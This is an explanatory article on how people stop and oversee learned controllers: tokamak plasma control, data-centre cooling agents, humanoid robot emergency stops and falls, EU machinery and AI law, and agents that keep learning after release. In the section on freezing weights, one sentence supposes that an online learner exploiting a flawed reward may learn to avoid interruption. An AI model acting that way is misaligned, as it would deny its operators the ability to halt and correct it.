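Magnetic sensors break, and a network trained only with a full set may respond badly when some are missing. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, May 2026) presents a controller trained to handle such failures. At the start of each simulated run, the researchers disabled each of the 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30 percent and replaced each disabled sensor's readings with an average value. The network received no list of the disabled sensors.

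They then tested it in simulation with 33 sensors disabled, the same ones that were out of use at DIII-D. Its average shape error was 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a network trained on exactly that set of failures. A network trained with only 10 percent of sensors missing had an error of 5.4 centimetres. A network trained with half the sensors missing had a slightly lower average error, 3.9 centimetres, but completely lost the intended type of plasma on some shapes.

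The table shows errors in two shots on the real machine and in a simulator with the same targets. Each cell gives the shape error first and the X-point error second, in centimetres.

| Shot | Network on DIII-D | Network in simulator | Conventional controller in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205576 | 3.41 / 6.91 | 4.50 / 2.76 | 1.87 / 1.04 |
| 205580, first target | 2.58 / 2.80 | 3.42 / 2.50 | 2.73 / 1.42 |
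| 205580, second target | 3.16 / 4.15 | 3.73 / 2.63 | 2.65 / 2.76 |

The conventional controller kept the plasma's shape more accurately than the network in the simulator, but it had been carefully tuned for these conditions. The network's advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors without a separate backup. So far, the team has shown this only for failures that operators find before the shot, and it leaves failures during a shot to future work.

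The 6.91-centimetre error didn't appear in either simulator. The researchers suspect it came from a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings. The conventional reconstruction program corrects for such an offset, but the network doesn't.

This controller also has a built-in probe, a single linear layer trained to predict the plasma's shape error from the network's internal numbers. This training encouraged the network to store the shape in a readable form. On the two real shots, the boundary points calculated from this layer were on average 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres from the conventional reconstruction. An observer can therefore follow the network's estimate of the shape 4,000 times a second. But the comparison measures the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, so an estimated point could be in the wrong place along the boundary without adding much to the error. That may matter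 for the X-point, which has to be at one particular place.

### What PACMAN does with a bad reading

Most learned controllers for tokamaks have been one-off experiments. PACMAN, a framework from Princeton, lets several of them share one system at the DIII-D tokamak. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes its four blocks. The first collects and checks sensor data, the second runs predictive models, the third decides what to do, and the fourth checks the commands and passes them on. PACMAN keeps only the latest cycle of data, usually 10 or 20 milliseconds, for comparison.

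One of its controllers tries to prevent tearing modes, instabilities in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects, letting heat escape. Conventional controllers can only respond after a tearing mode has started. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), a model in PACMAN predicts tearing modes about 200 milliseconds ahead. When the predicted probability passes 10 percent, the first of DIII-D's microwave sources turns its beam towards the region at risk, and at 20 percent the second does the same. An operator can easily understand this rule, even though a neural network calculates the probability.

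Changing the angle of a microwave mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to have an effect, which is half of the warning time. The model takes only 0.6 milliseconds. The slowest controller in the five experiments that Rothstein and colleagues describe takes 15 milliseconds and adjusts the plasma's density and rotation.

The safety checks mostly work by withholding commands. For example, if a temperature reading is below zero or too old, the models and controllers that need it don't run in that cycle. If two controllers issue conflicting commands for the same device, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. It also limits every command to a permitted range.

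Withholding a command is reasonable when PACMAN adjusts the heating and a faster controller holds the plasma in place, but it would be a poor rule for a network that controls the coils directly. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a later version could start a planned shutdown instead. They also warn that PACMAN is too slow to control vertical drifts that develop in less than a millisecond.

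### Ending a pulse without a disruption

In a disruption, the magnetic field suddenly stops confining the plasma, which releases large amounts of energy into the machine (Department of Energy, *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma*, 2025). The more current and heat the plasma holds, the worse the damage can be. An emergency stop meant to prevent this damage could cause it. If an operator cut power to the control coils while a tall plasma was at full current, the plasma would probably drift into the wall and disrupt.

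Operators instead use a ramp-down, in which they gradually reduce the plasma's current and heat. This is difficult in itself, because the plasma passes close to several limits on the way. One is the density limit, which physicists estimate with the Greenwald fraction:

f = πa²n / I

Here n is the density, a is half the plasma's width and I is its current, in suitable units. A disruption becomes likely as f approaches 1. If f is 0.8 and the operator halves the current before the density has fallen, f rises to 1.6. Shrinking the plasma lowers f, but it can move the plasma away from the walls that help stabilise it, or trigger other instabilities.

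*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a record-breaking campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, in which most disruptions happened during the final phase of a pulse. In one type of plasma there, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 percent.

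Wang and colleagues trained a model of how TCV's plasma behaves during a ramp-down. It is a state-space model in a broader sense than Mamba, because its update doesn't have to be linear:

rate of change of x = f(x, a)

The state x includes quantities such as the plasma's stored energy and density, and a is the set of controls. The model combines physical equations with small neural networks for the parts that physicists can't calculate well. Each number in the state has a physical meaning, so reading it doesn't require a probe. The training data came from 311 pulses, only five of which were close to the demanding conditions of the experiment.

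The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor. The researchers used it with reinforcement learning to find a schedule that would quickly reduce the current to 40 kA and the stored energy to 0.5 kJ. They varied the starting conditions and added errors, and penalised a schedule if its chance of breaking a limit was above 5 percent.

The result is a fixed timetable for the current, heating and shape. TCV's ordinary control system follows it, and no learned network runs during the shot. People can inspect the entire plan beforehand, which isn't possible with a network that chooses each voltage as it goes. But the timetable can't adapt if something unexpected happens.

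| TCV shots | Result |
|---|---|
| 81101 and 81102, earlier ramp-down | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kilojoules |
| 81635 | Reached the target before disrupting, but with poor position control |
| 81741 and 81745 | Used to fix an old software fault behind the poor control |
| 81751 | Disrupted after the plasma drifted vertically |
| 81830 | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82875 and 82876 | Ended below 40 kA, faster than the earlier ramp-down |
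| 82877 and 82878, starting from 170 kA | Both ended below 40 kA |

The other shots started from 140 kA. In shot 81751, the planned shape was stable, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. The researchers then added random gap errors to the simulations. Shot 82875 had similar errors without becoming much less stable.

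The last two shots tested a higher current, for which the model had no ramp-down data. In shot 82877, the machine lost heating power, and a tearing mode was already present when the ramp-down began. The plasma didn't disrupt, but the timetable hadn't accounted for either problem, so luck may have helped.

The new ramp-downs ended with less stored energy than earlier ones, a statistically significant difference. The improvement in current was significant only when the two shots used to fix the software were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the experiment had just nine shots. They also note that the schedules were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

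Retraining the model and finding a new schedule took less than ten hours, which is fast enough to do between days of experiments but too slow to respond to a problem in a running plasma. An operator must therefore prepare the ramp-down before the pulse starts. Wang and colleagues suggest that future machines could store a library of schedules or adjust one in real time.

### Cooling with five minutes between commands

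Google's cooling controller is much easier to stop than the plasma controller, because the equipment already works without it. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to data-centre operators, who then changed them by hand. The operators found this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that makes the changes itself.

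Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system rejects settings that have low confidence or would break the operators' safety rules, and sends the best remaining ones to the data centre. A local control system then checks them against its own rules before applying them.

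Operators can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier, although Google had deliberately limited the AI to a narrow range of settings.

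Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe a similar agent in more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested it at a university and at a commercial building with shops, homes and a clinic, where it controlled the chiller plants that produce cold water for air conditioning. The agent had to choose 12 settings within one minute of receiving new readings. It considered about 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 rules on the settings. For each combination, a group of networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities, such as temperatures, that had to stay within limits.

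The agent kept a combination only if it satisfied this condition for every limit:

μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets how cautious the agent is, and u is the limit. For example, suppose the water must stay below 8°C and α is 1. If the average prediction is 7.5°C and the disagreement is 0.4°C, the total is 7.9°C and the agent accepts the combination of settings. If the disagreement is 0.6°C, the total is 8.1°C and the agent rejects it. The agent usually picked the accepted combination with the lowest energy use, but occasionally tried another to learn from it.

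*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the agent handed control back to the conventional program when no permitted action was safe. Luo and colleagues found that this sometimes happened because the managers' rules contradicted each other and left no permitted settings, not because the plant was in danger. The conventional program broke some of the limits about as often as the agent did. The team had to work with the managers to find out which limits were necessary.

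The agent retrained every day on the latest data, so its policy kept changing over the months of use. Its training target was the average energy use over a period after each action. As with Sarsa, an override during that period could therefore affect what it learned.

For three months at each site, the agent and the conventional program controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out data from the two hours after each switch, because the previous controller's effects could last that long. The agent saved 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the commercial building, compared with the conventional program under similar weather and demand.

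It is harder to establish how widely such systems are used now. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, reported in August that operators increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, but that the claimed savings are often difficult to compare. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says the technology has been deployed across Google's global fleet since 2016, but the system from that year only gave recommendations. In 2018 Gamble and Gao said only that the automatic version ran in "multiple" data centres. The economics survey doesn't count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller could instead predict outcomes and pick the best one. The survey counts the chiller agent, but notes that the evidence comes from two trials, not a lasting rollout.

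### Time for a human decision

Suppose a trained operator needs a quarter of a second to press a button after an expected warning. This is optimistic, since it leaves no time to work out what has gone wrong.

| Controller | Time between commands | Commands before the operator reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Coils at TCV | 0.1 milliseconds | 2,500 |
| Shape control at DIII-D | 0.25 milliseconds | 1,000 |
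| PACMAN | About 20 milliseconds | About 12 |
| Chiller plants | 5 minutes | Usually none |

How quickly the plant can reach a dangerous state matters more than the time between commands, because a person may be able to ignore many small commands and still step in before any harm is done. For the fastest vertical instability at TCV, that time was 3.3 milliseconds in the earlier calculation, so the operator would be about 75 times too slow. Even the 200-millisecond warning of a tearing mode would run out 50 milliseconds before the operator pressed the button.

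A cooling plant changes far more slowly. Suppose a building produces 700 kilowatts of heat, its cold-water system holds 100 cubic metres, and the chillers stop. Warming that much water by one degree takes about 419,000 kilojoules, so the temperature rises by 0.1 degrees a minute. The operator has about 50 minutes before the water is five degrees too warm. With four times the heat and a fifth of the water, the operator has two and a half minutes, which is enough to press a button but perhaps not to find the fault.

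The cooling controller issues a command every five minutes, or 288 a day. A person has time to check any one of them, but if each check took two minutes, checking them all would take 9.6 hours a day for one plant. This helps explain why Google's operators wanted the system to act by itself. They can still set its limits, watch for unusual behavior and take over when necessary.

At a tokamak, people have to do most of this work between pulses. TCV's main test of the DeepMind controller lasted about a second, which gave an operator only enough time to press a button that started an automatic response. The researchers could then spend hours studying the data and changing the controller before the next attempt. A fusion power plant will need much longer pulses with fewer breaks, so its operators will have to rely more on fallback controllers and ramp-downs that can start without them.

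## A walking robot that falls when its power is cut

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its controller keeps adjusting its joints. The emergency stop on many factory machines cuts the power, which would make the robot fall and might hurt someone nearby, so humanoid robots need a different kind of emergency stop. Like a fusion plasma, a walking robot must stay under control until it has shut down safely.

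### Digit's balance controller

Digit is a humanoid robot that moves boxes in warehouses. According to Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, one small network, an LSTM with fewer than a million weights, controls its whole body. The network trained for decades of simulated time over three or four days, then worked on the real robot without further training. An LSTM layer with n units needs more than 4n² weights, so if the network has a single layer, it has fewer than 500 units. Each unit carries two numbers from one time step to the next, so the network's entire memory would be fewer than 1,000 numbers.

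Other programs set target positions for the robot's hands and torso, and the network computes the footsteps and joint movements needed to reach them without falling. When Digit shopped for groceries in a demonstration, an object detector located the items and a simple planning program worked through the steps. Agility has also used Google's Gemini to supply the targets.

The company describes the network as an "always on" safety layer. An operator can stop the planner or the language model above it, and the robot will keep balancing. Most learned walking controllers follow a target speed, so if the planner crashes after setting a speed of one metre per second, the robot might keep walking until some other rule stops it. Digit's controller follows a target position, so without new instructions the robot should go to the last position and stay there, even if someone pushes it. This follows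 from the design, but only tests on the robot could confirm it.

Stopping the planner doesn't help if the balancing network goes wrong, or if the robot is pressing someone against a shelf. In either case, the operator has to stop the body.

### Stop categories

Safety engineers divide machine stops into three categories, which Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) explains:

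- *Category 0* cuts power to the motors immediately.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- *Category 2* brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Category 0 suits a robot arm bolted to the floor. Brakes can hold its joints and its base can't tip over, so it stays safe without energy or software. Some ordinary machines, such as cold mills, need category 1 because they have to lower the tension in the sheet metal before the power goes off.

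A biped doesn't fit any of the stop categories well. Category 0 makes it fall, and so does category 1, unless the robot sits or lies down before the power goes off. Standing still with the motors running matches the definition of category 2, but Control Design notes that emergency stops are not category 2 stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) tentatively compares a balanced standstill to category 1, but leaves the question open because the team hasn't verified whether and when its robot removes power.

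### How long a fall takes

With its joints locked, a falling robot behaves roughly like a rigid rod that pivots at the feet. For a uniform rod of length L that leans at an angle θ from its balance point, the angular acceleration is:

θ″ = (3g / 2L) sin θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the rod starts from rest at a small angle θ_0, the lean grows as:

θ(t) = θ_0 cosh(kt), with k = √(3g / 2L)

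The function cosh grows slowly at first, then almost exponentially. The average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE. That height gives k = 3.0 per second, so once the fall is underway, the lean doubles about every 0.23 seconds. The last column below uses the full equation because the approximation fails at large angles.

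| Lean at the start | Time to reach 15 degrees | Time to hit the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.13 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| 3 degrees | 0.76 seconds | 1.38 seconds |
| 5 degrees | 0.59 seconds | 1.21 seconds |

The head would hit the ground at √(3gL), or 6.9 metres per second (about 25 kilometres per hour). If the power fails and no brakes lock the joints, the legs can fold as well. Hips in free fall would drop 0.9 metres in 0.43 seconds, but friction in real joints slows the collapse.

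Suppose the robot can't recover once it leans more than 15 degrees. Starting from 3 degrees, it reaches that angle in 0.76 seconds, and a person who needs a quarter of a second to press a button uses a third of that time. The robot in the Siemens experiments takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after it receives the command. A controlled stop therefore has to begin while the robot is still well balanced, because there may be too little time once it is visibly falling.

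### Stopping on its feet

Ding and colleagues tested a balanced stop on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, which carried small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, covered the open side of the work area. If a person broke a beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a wireless signal to the robot, and onboard software commanded the walking policy to stop and stand. The robot also had to stop if it lost the wireless connection. The team interrupted it in four ways, three times each, and the G1 came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

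Twelve successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 percent. The timing of the stop also matters, because a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly can knock it over.

The stopping time determines how far away the light curtain must be. The relevant standard uses this formula:

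S = KT + C

S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the danger, K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the beams detect them. Ding and colleagues calculate a worst-case T of about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.76 metres before adding C. That is already more than the shorter side of their 3-by-1.5-metre work area. Their figure appears to assume a normal wireless delay. With the longest delay the system allows before it treats the signal as lost, their numbers give a T of 1.27 seconds and a distance of 2.04 metres before adding C. If the robot is walking towards the person, the distance must be larger still.

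The harder problem is showing how reliable the stop is. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the sensor, the safety controller and the switches that cut the power together have about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, the balancing policy replaces the switches, and nobody has established a comparable figure for it. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". The software that receives the stop signal runs on the robot's ordinary computer, which isn't safety-rated, so it doesn't close the gap.

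### Whether a stop would work right now

A robot can keep its balance during a stop and still hit something. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, used a fallback controller that brings a G1 into an upright stance with its arms in a set position. They simulated stops from different moments in a task where the robot picks up an object and carries it away. Between 27 and 30 percent of the stops in their main simulated dataset failed. In a typical failure, the legs stood still but the upper body hit something, because the fallback controller doesn't take the robot's surroundings into account.

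The team then trained a network to predict, from the robot's current state, whether a stop would succeed. The network could trigger a stop while it would still work. On movements recorded from a real G1, with the stops simulated, it recognised 94.1 percent of the unsafe states and 70.0 percent of the safe ones. If 35 percent of states are unsafe, as in the training data, then out of 1,000 states the network would miss about 21 unsafe ones and raise about 195 false alarms. In simulation, higher floor friction reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because the feet gripped and the robot tipped over them.

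Sun and colleagues suggest that a more cautious setting, which catches over 99 percent of unsafe states in simulation, meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. That claim seems too strong. Prather and Keller explain that safety integrity levels depend on the probability of dangerous failures per hour and on measures against design errors, and a percentage of correctly classified states doesn't establish either. A later paper by Ding and colleagues, who include three of the Siemens researchers who worked on the monitor, says that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument.

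Prather and Keller think failure rates are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall with every part working as designed, for example when someone pushes it too hard. They would rather measure how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks and under particular disturbances.

### Levels of fault behavior

*IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports the findings of the IEEE group, whose more than 60 members worked for over a year. Having all joints braked and the power off is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but one of the group's main findings is that it isn't necessarily safe for a humanoid, so engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

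The group's report is not a standard, but it offers an example of how a future one could classify a robot's response to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to all components immediately |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take energy out of its movement |
| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller and cover dangerous parts, whatever is around it |
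| 3 | Observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 3-1 | Does the same, with enough reserve power to finish after the main supply fails |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure or power loss won't endanger people nearby |

A level 2 robot could curl up on top of a child. A level 3 robot avoids this only if its sensors and planning software still work after the fault. A level 4 robot takes precautions before the fault, for example by holding itself so that it would collapse away from the nearest person. That may be impossible in an aisle with people on both sides.

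Keeping people at a distance is a simpler precaution. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone whose radius equals the robot's height and whose shape changes with the robot's movement. For the average humanoid, a circle of that radius covers 8.3 square metres, which would remove much of the advantage of a robot that can work in spaces built for people.

### Learning to fall

A robot that cannot avoid falling can still control how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks for a G1. A small recurrent network monitors the joints and the body's tilt, and when it detects an unavoidable fall, a second network takes over from the walking policy. They trained the second network with reinforcement learning to reduce the impact and protect expensive parts, penalizing force on the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as the same force on the torso.

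The researchers compared it with three other responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In "damping", the motors resist movement without holding a pose.

| Response | Average peak contact force, newtons | Contact with protected parts, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 | 99 |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 | 82 |
| Damping | 3,138 | 56 |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 0.7 |

On the real robot, SafeFall reduced the peak impulse by 22 percent compared with damping, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds, similar to the 18 percent reduction in simulation. These reductions are much smaller than the one in contact force because impulse is force added up over time, and the ground has to stop the robot's momentum however it lands. A good landing mainly spreads the impulse over a longer time and more of the body, which lowers the peak force. The team didn't report contact forces for the real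 falls, so the largest improvement has been shown only in simulation.

The first network predicted falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact. In the rod model, a robot of the G1's height already leans about 24 degrees by then, which is too far for a normal stop but leaves enough time to move its arms. The network wrongly predicted a fall in 0.06 percent of stable states. At 50 predictions a second, that would mean a false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. The errors probably cluster in the unusually rough walking used for testing, and the real robot had no false alarms when the researchers pushed it gently. SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it doesn't cover falls on stairs, which can be among the worst.

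Other researchers have found similar ways to land. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to form a triangle with its arm, which spreads the impact over several joints. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined falling and getting up in one policy, starting from five recordings of people. In their simulations, a robot that switched off its motors as it fell suffered the hardest impacts. In one demonstration, a robot using their policy regained its balance after half a second without motor torque, so a very short power failure does not necessarily cause a fall.

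Padding still works after a category 0 stop, which removes the power a robot needs to perform a learned landing. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested soft protectors on a full-size robot in real falls, including some caused by power loss. The median impact pressure dropped from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals, and the padded robot withstood more than thirty consecutive falls without visible damage.

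These experiments mainly measure damage to the robot. SafeFall's reward doesn't include people, and its sensors can't detect them. A robot that twists to protect its camera could land on someone it would otherwise have missed. To reach level 3 of the IEEE scheme, the robot would have to detect where people are and take their positions into account as it falls.

### A standard in preparation

No published international safety standard deals specifically with robots that have to balance. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with people without working on the same object. Wise also complained that the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025).

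ISO, the international standards organization, lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, which means the responsible committee is still reviewing the standard's text. The next version will need approval from at least 75 percent of the national members that vote, under the rules in ISO (2026). A parallel project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

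The draft covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out robots in homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace.

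Much of the disagreement so far is about what such a standard should require and how long companies should wait for it. Wise argues that the usual method for mobile robots, stopping before they touch anything, doesn't suit a machine meant to handle things. Oitzman argues that companies can't safely deploy humanoids among people until the new standards are finished. The leader of the IEEE group expected that to take 18 to 36 months from September 2025. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028. The leaders of the US delegation include employees of the robot makers Agility and Boston Dynamics, who know the machines well but have a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

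### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It mainly binds manufacturers, including foreign ones that sell in the EU, but importers and distributors have duties too. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine can become subject to the manufacturer's obligations.

Under the regulation, a machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop. Most machines also need an emergency stop, which must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A loss of power must not lead to a dangerous situation. The energy supply to the motors must normally be cut once the machine has stopped, but if there are operational reasons to leave it on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. That exception could allow a robot to stand still under power, but the rule on power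 loss is harder for a biped to meet.

The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. Providers, the companies that put such a system on the market, must build in the means for human oversight, and deployers, the organizations that use it, must assign competent people to carry it out. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI that serves as a safety component of a machine counts as high-risk if the machine needs an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that describes a balancing network whose weights no longer change.

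The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties on AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers can't rely on the original date.

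## Agents that never stop learning

An agent that learns online keeps changing its weights while people use it. Nearly all the systems described so far finished learning before their release, so engineers could test the weights and rely on them staying the same. An online learner may change its policy many times a second. Someone who wants to stop it has to decide whether to stop the machine, the learning or both, and whether to restore an earlier policy.

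### One update from one step

In streaming learning, the purest form of online learning, the agent takes a step, adjusts its weights and discards the experience. The adjustment depends on the temporal-difference error, which compares the value the agent expected with what the next step suggests:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the old and new situations. The reward r and the discount factor γ are the same as in Q-learning and Sarsa, which make the same kind of correction.

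Suppose the cart's agent estimates value with just two weights, as 90 − 5 × lean, where the lean is in degrees. At a lean of 2 degrees, the estimate is 80. The agent pushes the cart, gets a reward of 1, and the lean grows to 2.4 degrees, where the estimate is 78. With γ at 0.99, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 78 − 80, or −1.78, so the step went slightly worse than expected. Each weight then moves by the error, times a step size (here 0.01), times the weight's influence on the estimate:

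first weight: 90 + 0.01 × (−1.78) × 1 = 89.98

second weight: −5 + 0.01 × (−1.78) × 2 = −5.04

The estimate for 2 degrees falls from 80 to 79.91, and the policy becomes slightly less likely to repeat that push. But the estimate for a lean of 10 degrees falls four times as much, from 40 to 39.63, even though the agent hasn't been near that angle. In a big network, updates like this can wipe out earlier knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most modern methods reduce it by storing many steps and averaging over a batch of them.

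### The case for learning in use

The main argument for online learning is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton explains that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening there, so it has to keep changing. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes this as a problem of tracking the world instead of memorising it.

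Not everyone accepts that agents must keep learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this premise with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which implies that an agent trained on enough varied experience would converge on the underlying rules of reality. Such an agent could operate in the real world without further learning.

Sutton's proposal for an agent that never stops learning is the OaK architecture, short for "Options and Knowledge". According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the agent learns continually, and every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent builds up abstract ideas in five steps. A household robot might go through them like this:

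1. It constructs a feature, such as "the cup is in my hand".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a policy for the subtask plus a rule for when to end it.
4. It learns a model that predicts what happens when it follows the option.
5. It plans with that model, for example by combining "pick up the cup" with "go to the sink".

Nobody has built the whole of OaK. According to galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 talk, Sutton said that some parts depend on first solving continual learning in deep networks, and that for others there were many ideas but no specific proposal.

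In 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto to pursue this approach. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which presents an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. Standard training adjusts all the weights in response to each error and so absorbs noise, while NetworkIDBD learns to give credit only to signals that help with prediction. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than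 20 watts alone, but he expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

In the June 2026 position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi consider agents that can't represent or find the best policy but still receive a trustworthy reward after deployment. They argue that such an agent should keep learning because its world will change in four ways: its own actions change the world, outside conditions shift, people revise its goals, and situations come up that training didn't cover.

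One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to developers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its makers release a retrained model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Online learning led to 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders began learning online in 2021 and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

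Cursor's example supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Each model has fixed weights from its release until the next one replaces it, and the updates combine data from many users. This is very frequent retraining, and it still gives people a chance to test each version. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning, but they want the agent to decide when and how to update, without waiting for people.

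### The case for freezing

Engineers can test a model with frozen weights for months, list its failures, and reproduce an incident by running the same weights on the same inputs. Every copy behaves alike, so when they find a fault in one, they can correct it in all of them. An online learner lacks these advantages by default because its weights keep changing. Its rewards can also teach it the wrong behavior. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a worn sensor could give false readings and corrupt what the agent learns. A flaw in the reward is also worse in an online learner, because the agent can find it at any point while it is in use, and it may learn to avoid interruption.

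Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people checked it in training and then froze it. He said his biggest ambition is a mind that can keep itself coherent while it changes.

An agent with frozen weights can also adapt by storing what it learns in its memory. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a transformer agent that keeps at most its last 32 steps in detail and compresses everything earlier into a fixed-size summary. The whole memory takes up about 250 kilobytes, whereas a memory of the full history would grow by 6 kilobytes per step, reaching about 5 gigabytes after a day at ten steps a second.

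In one test, the agent repeatedly had to search a dark room for a key and then a door. It trained on tasks of 500 steps but maintained its performance for 4,000 steps with its weights frozen. Clearing the summary removed its benefit, and inserting the summary from another task steered the agent towards that task. This is useful for an operator, who could return the agent to a known starting point by erasing the 250-kilobyte summary.

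But 4,000 steps at ten a second is less than seven minutes, and the new rooms were of the same kind as those in training. A memory can adapt only in ways that the frozen weights allow. Behdin and colleagues accept that adapting through memory can in principle count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough. They also argue that fixed policies are dangerous too, since they either degrade or need people to step in. A frozen policy can decay, but when people have to step in, they also get a chance to test the replacement. For a machine that can hurt someone, freezing looks like the better default as long as retraining can keep up with the changes.

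### How networks lose the ability to learn

Ordinary networks are bad at continual learning. Besides forgetting old knowledge, they gradually lose the ability to learn new things. Researchers call this second problem loss of plasticity. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of images apart, such as cats and houses. It got up to 88 percent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

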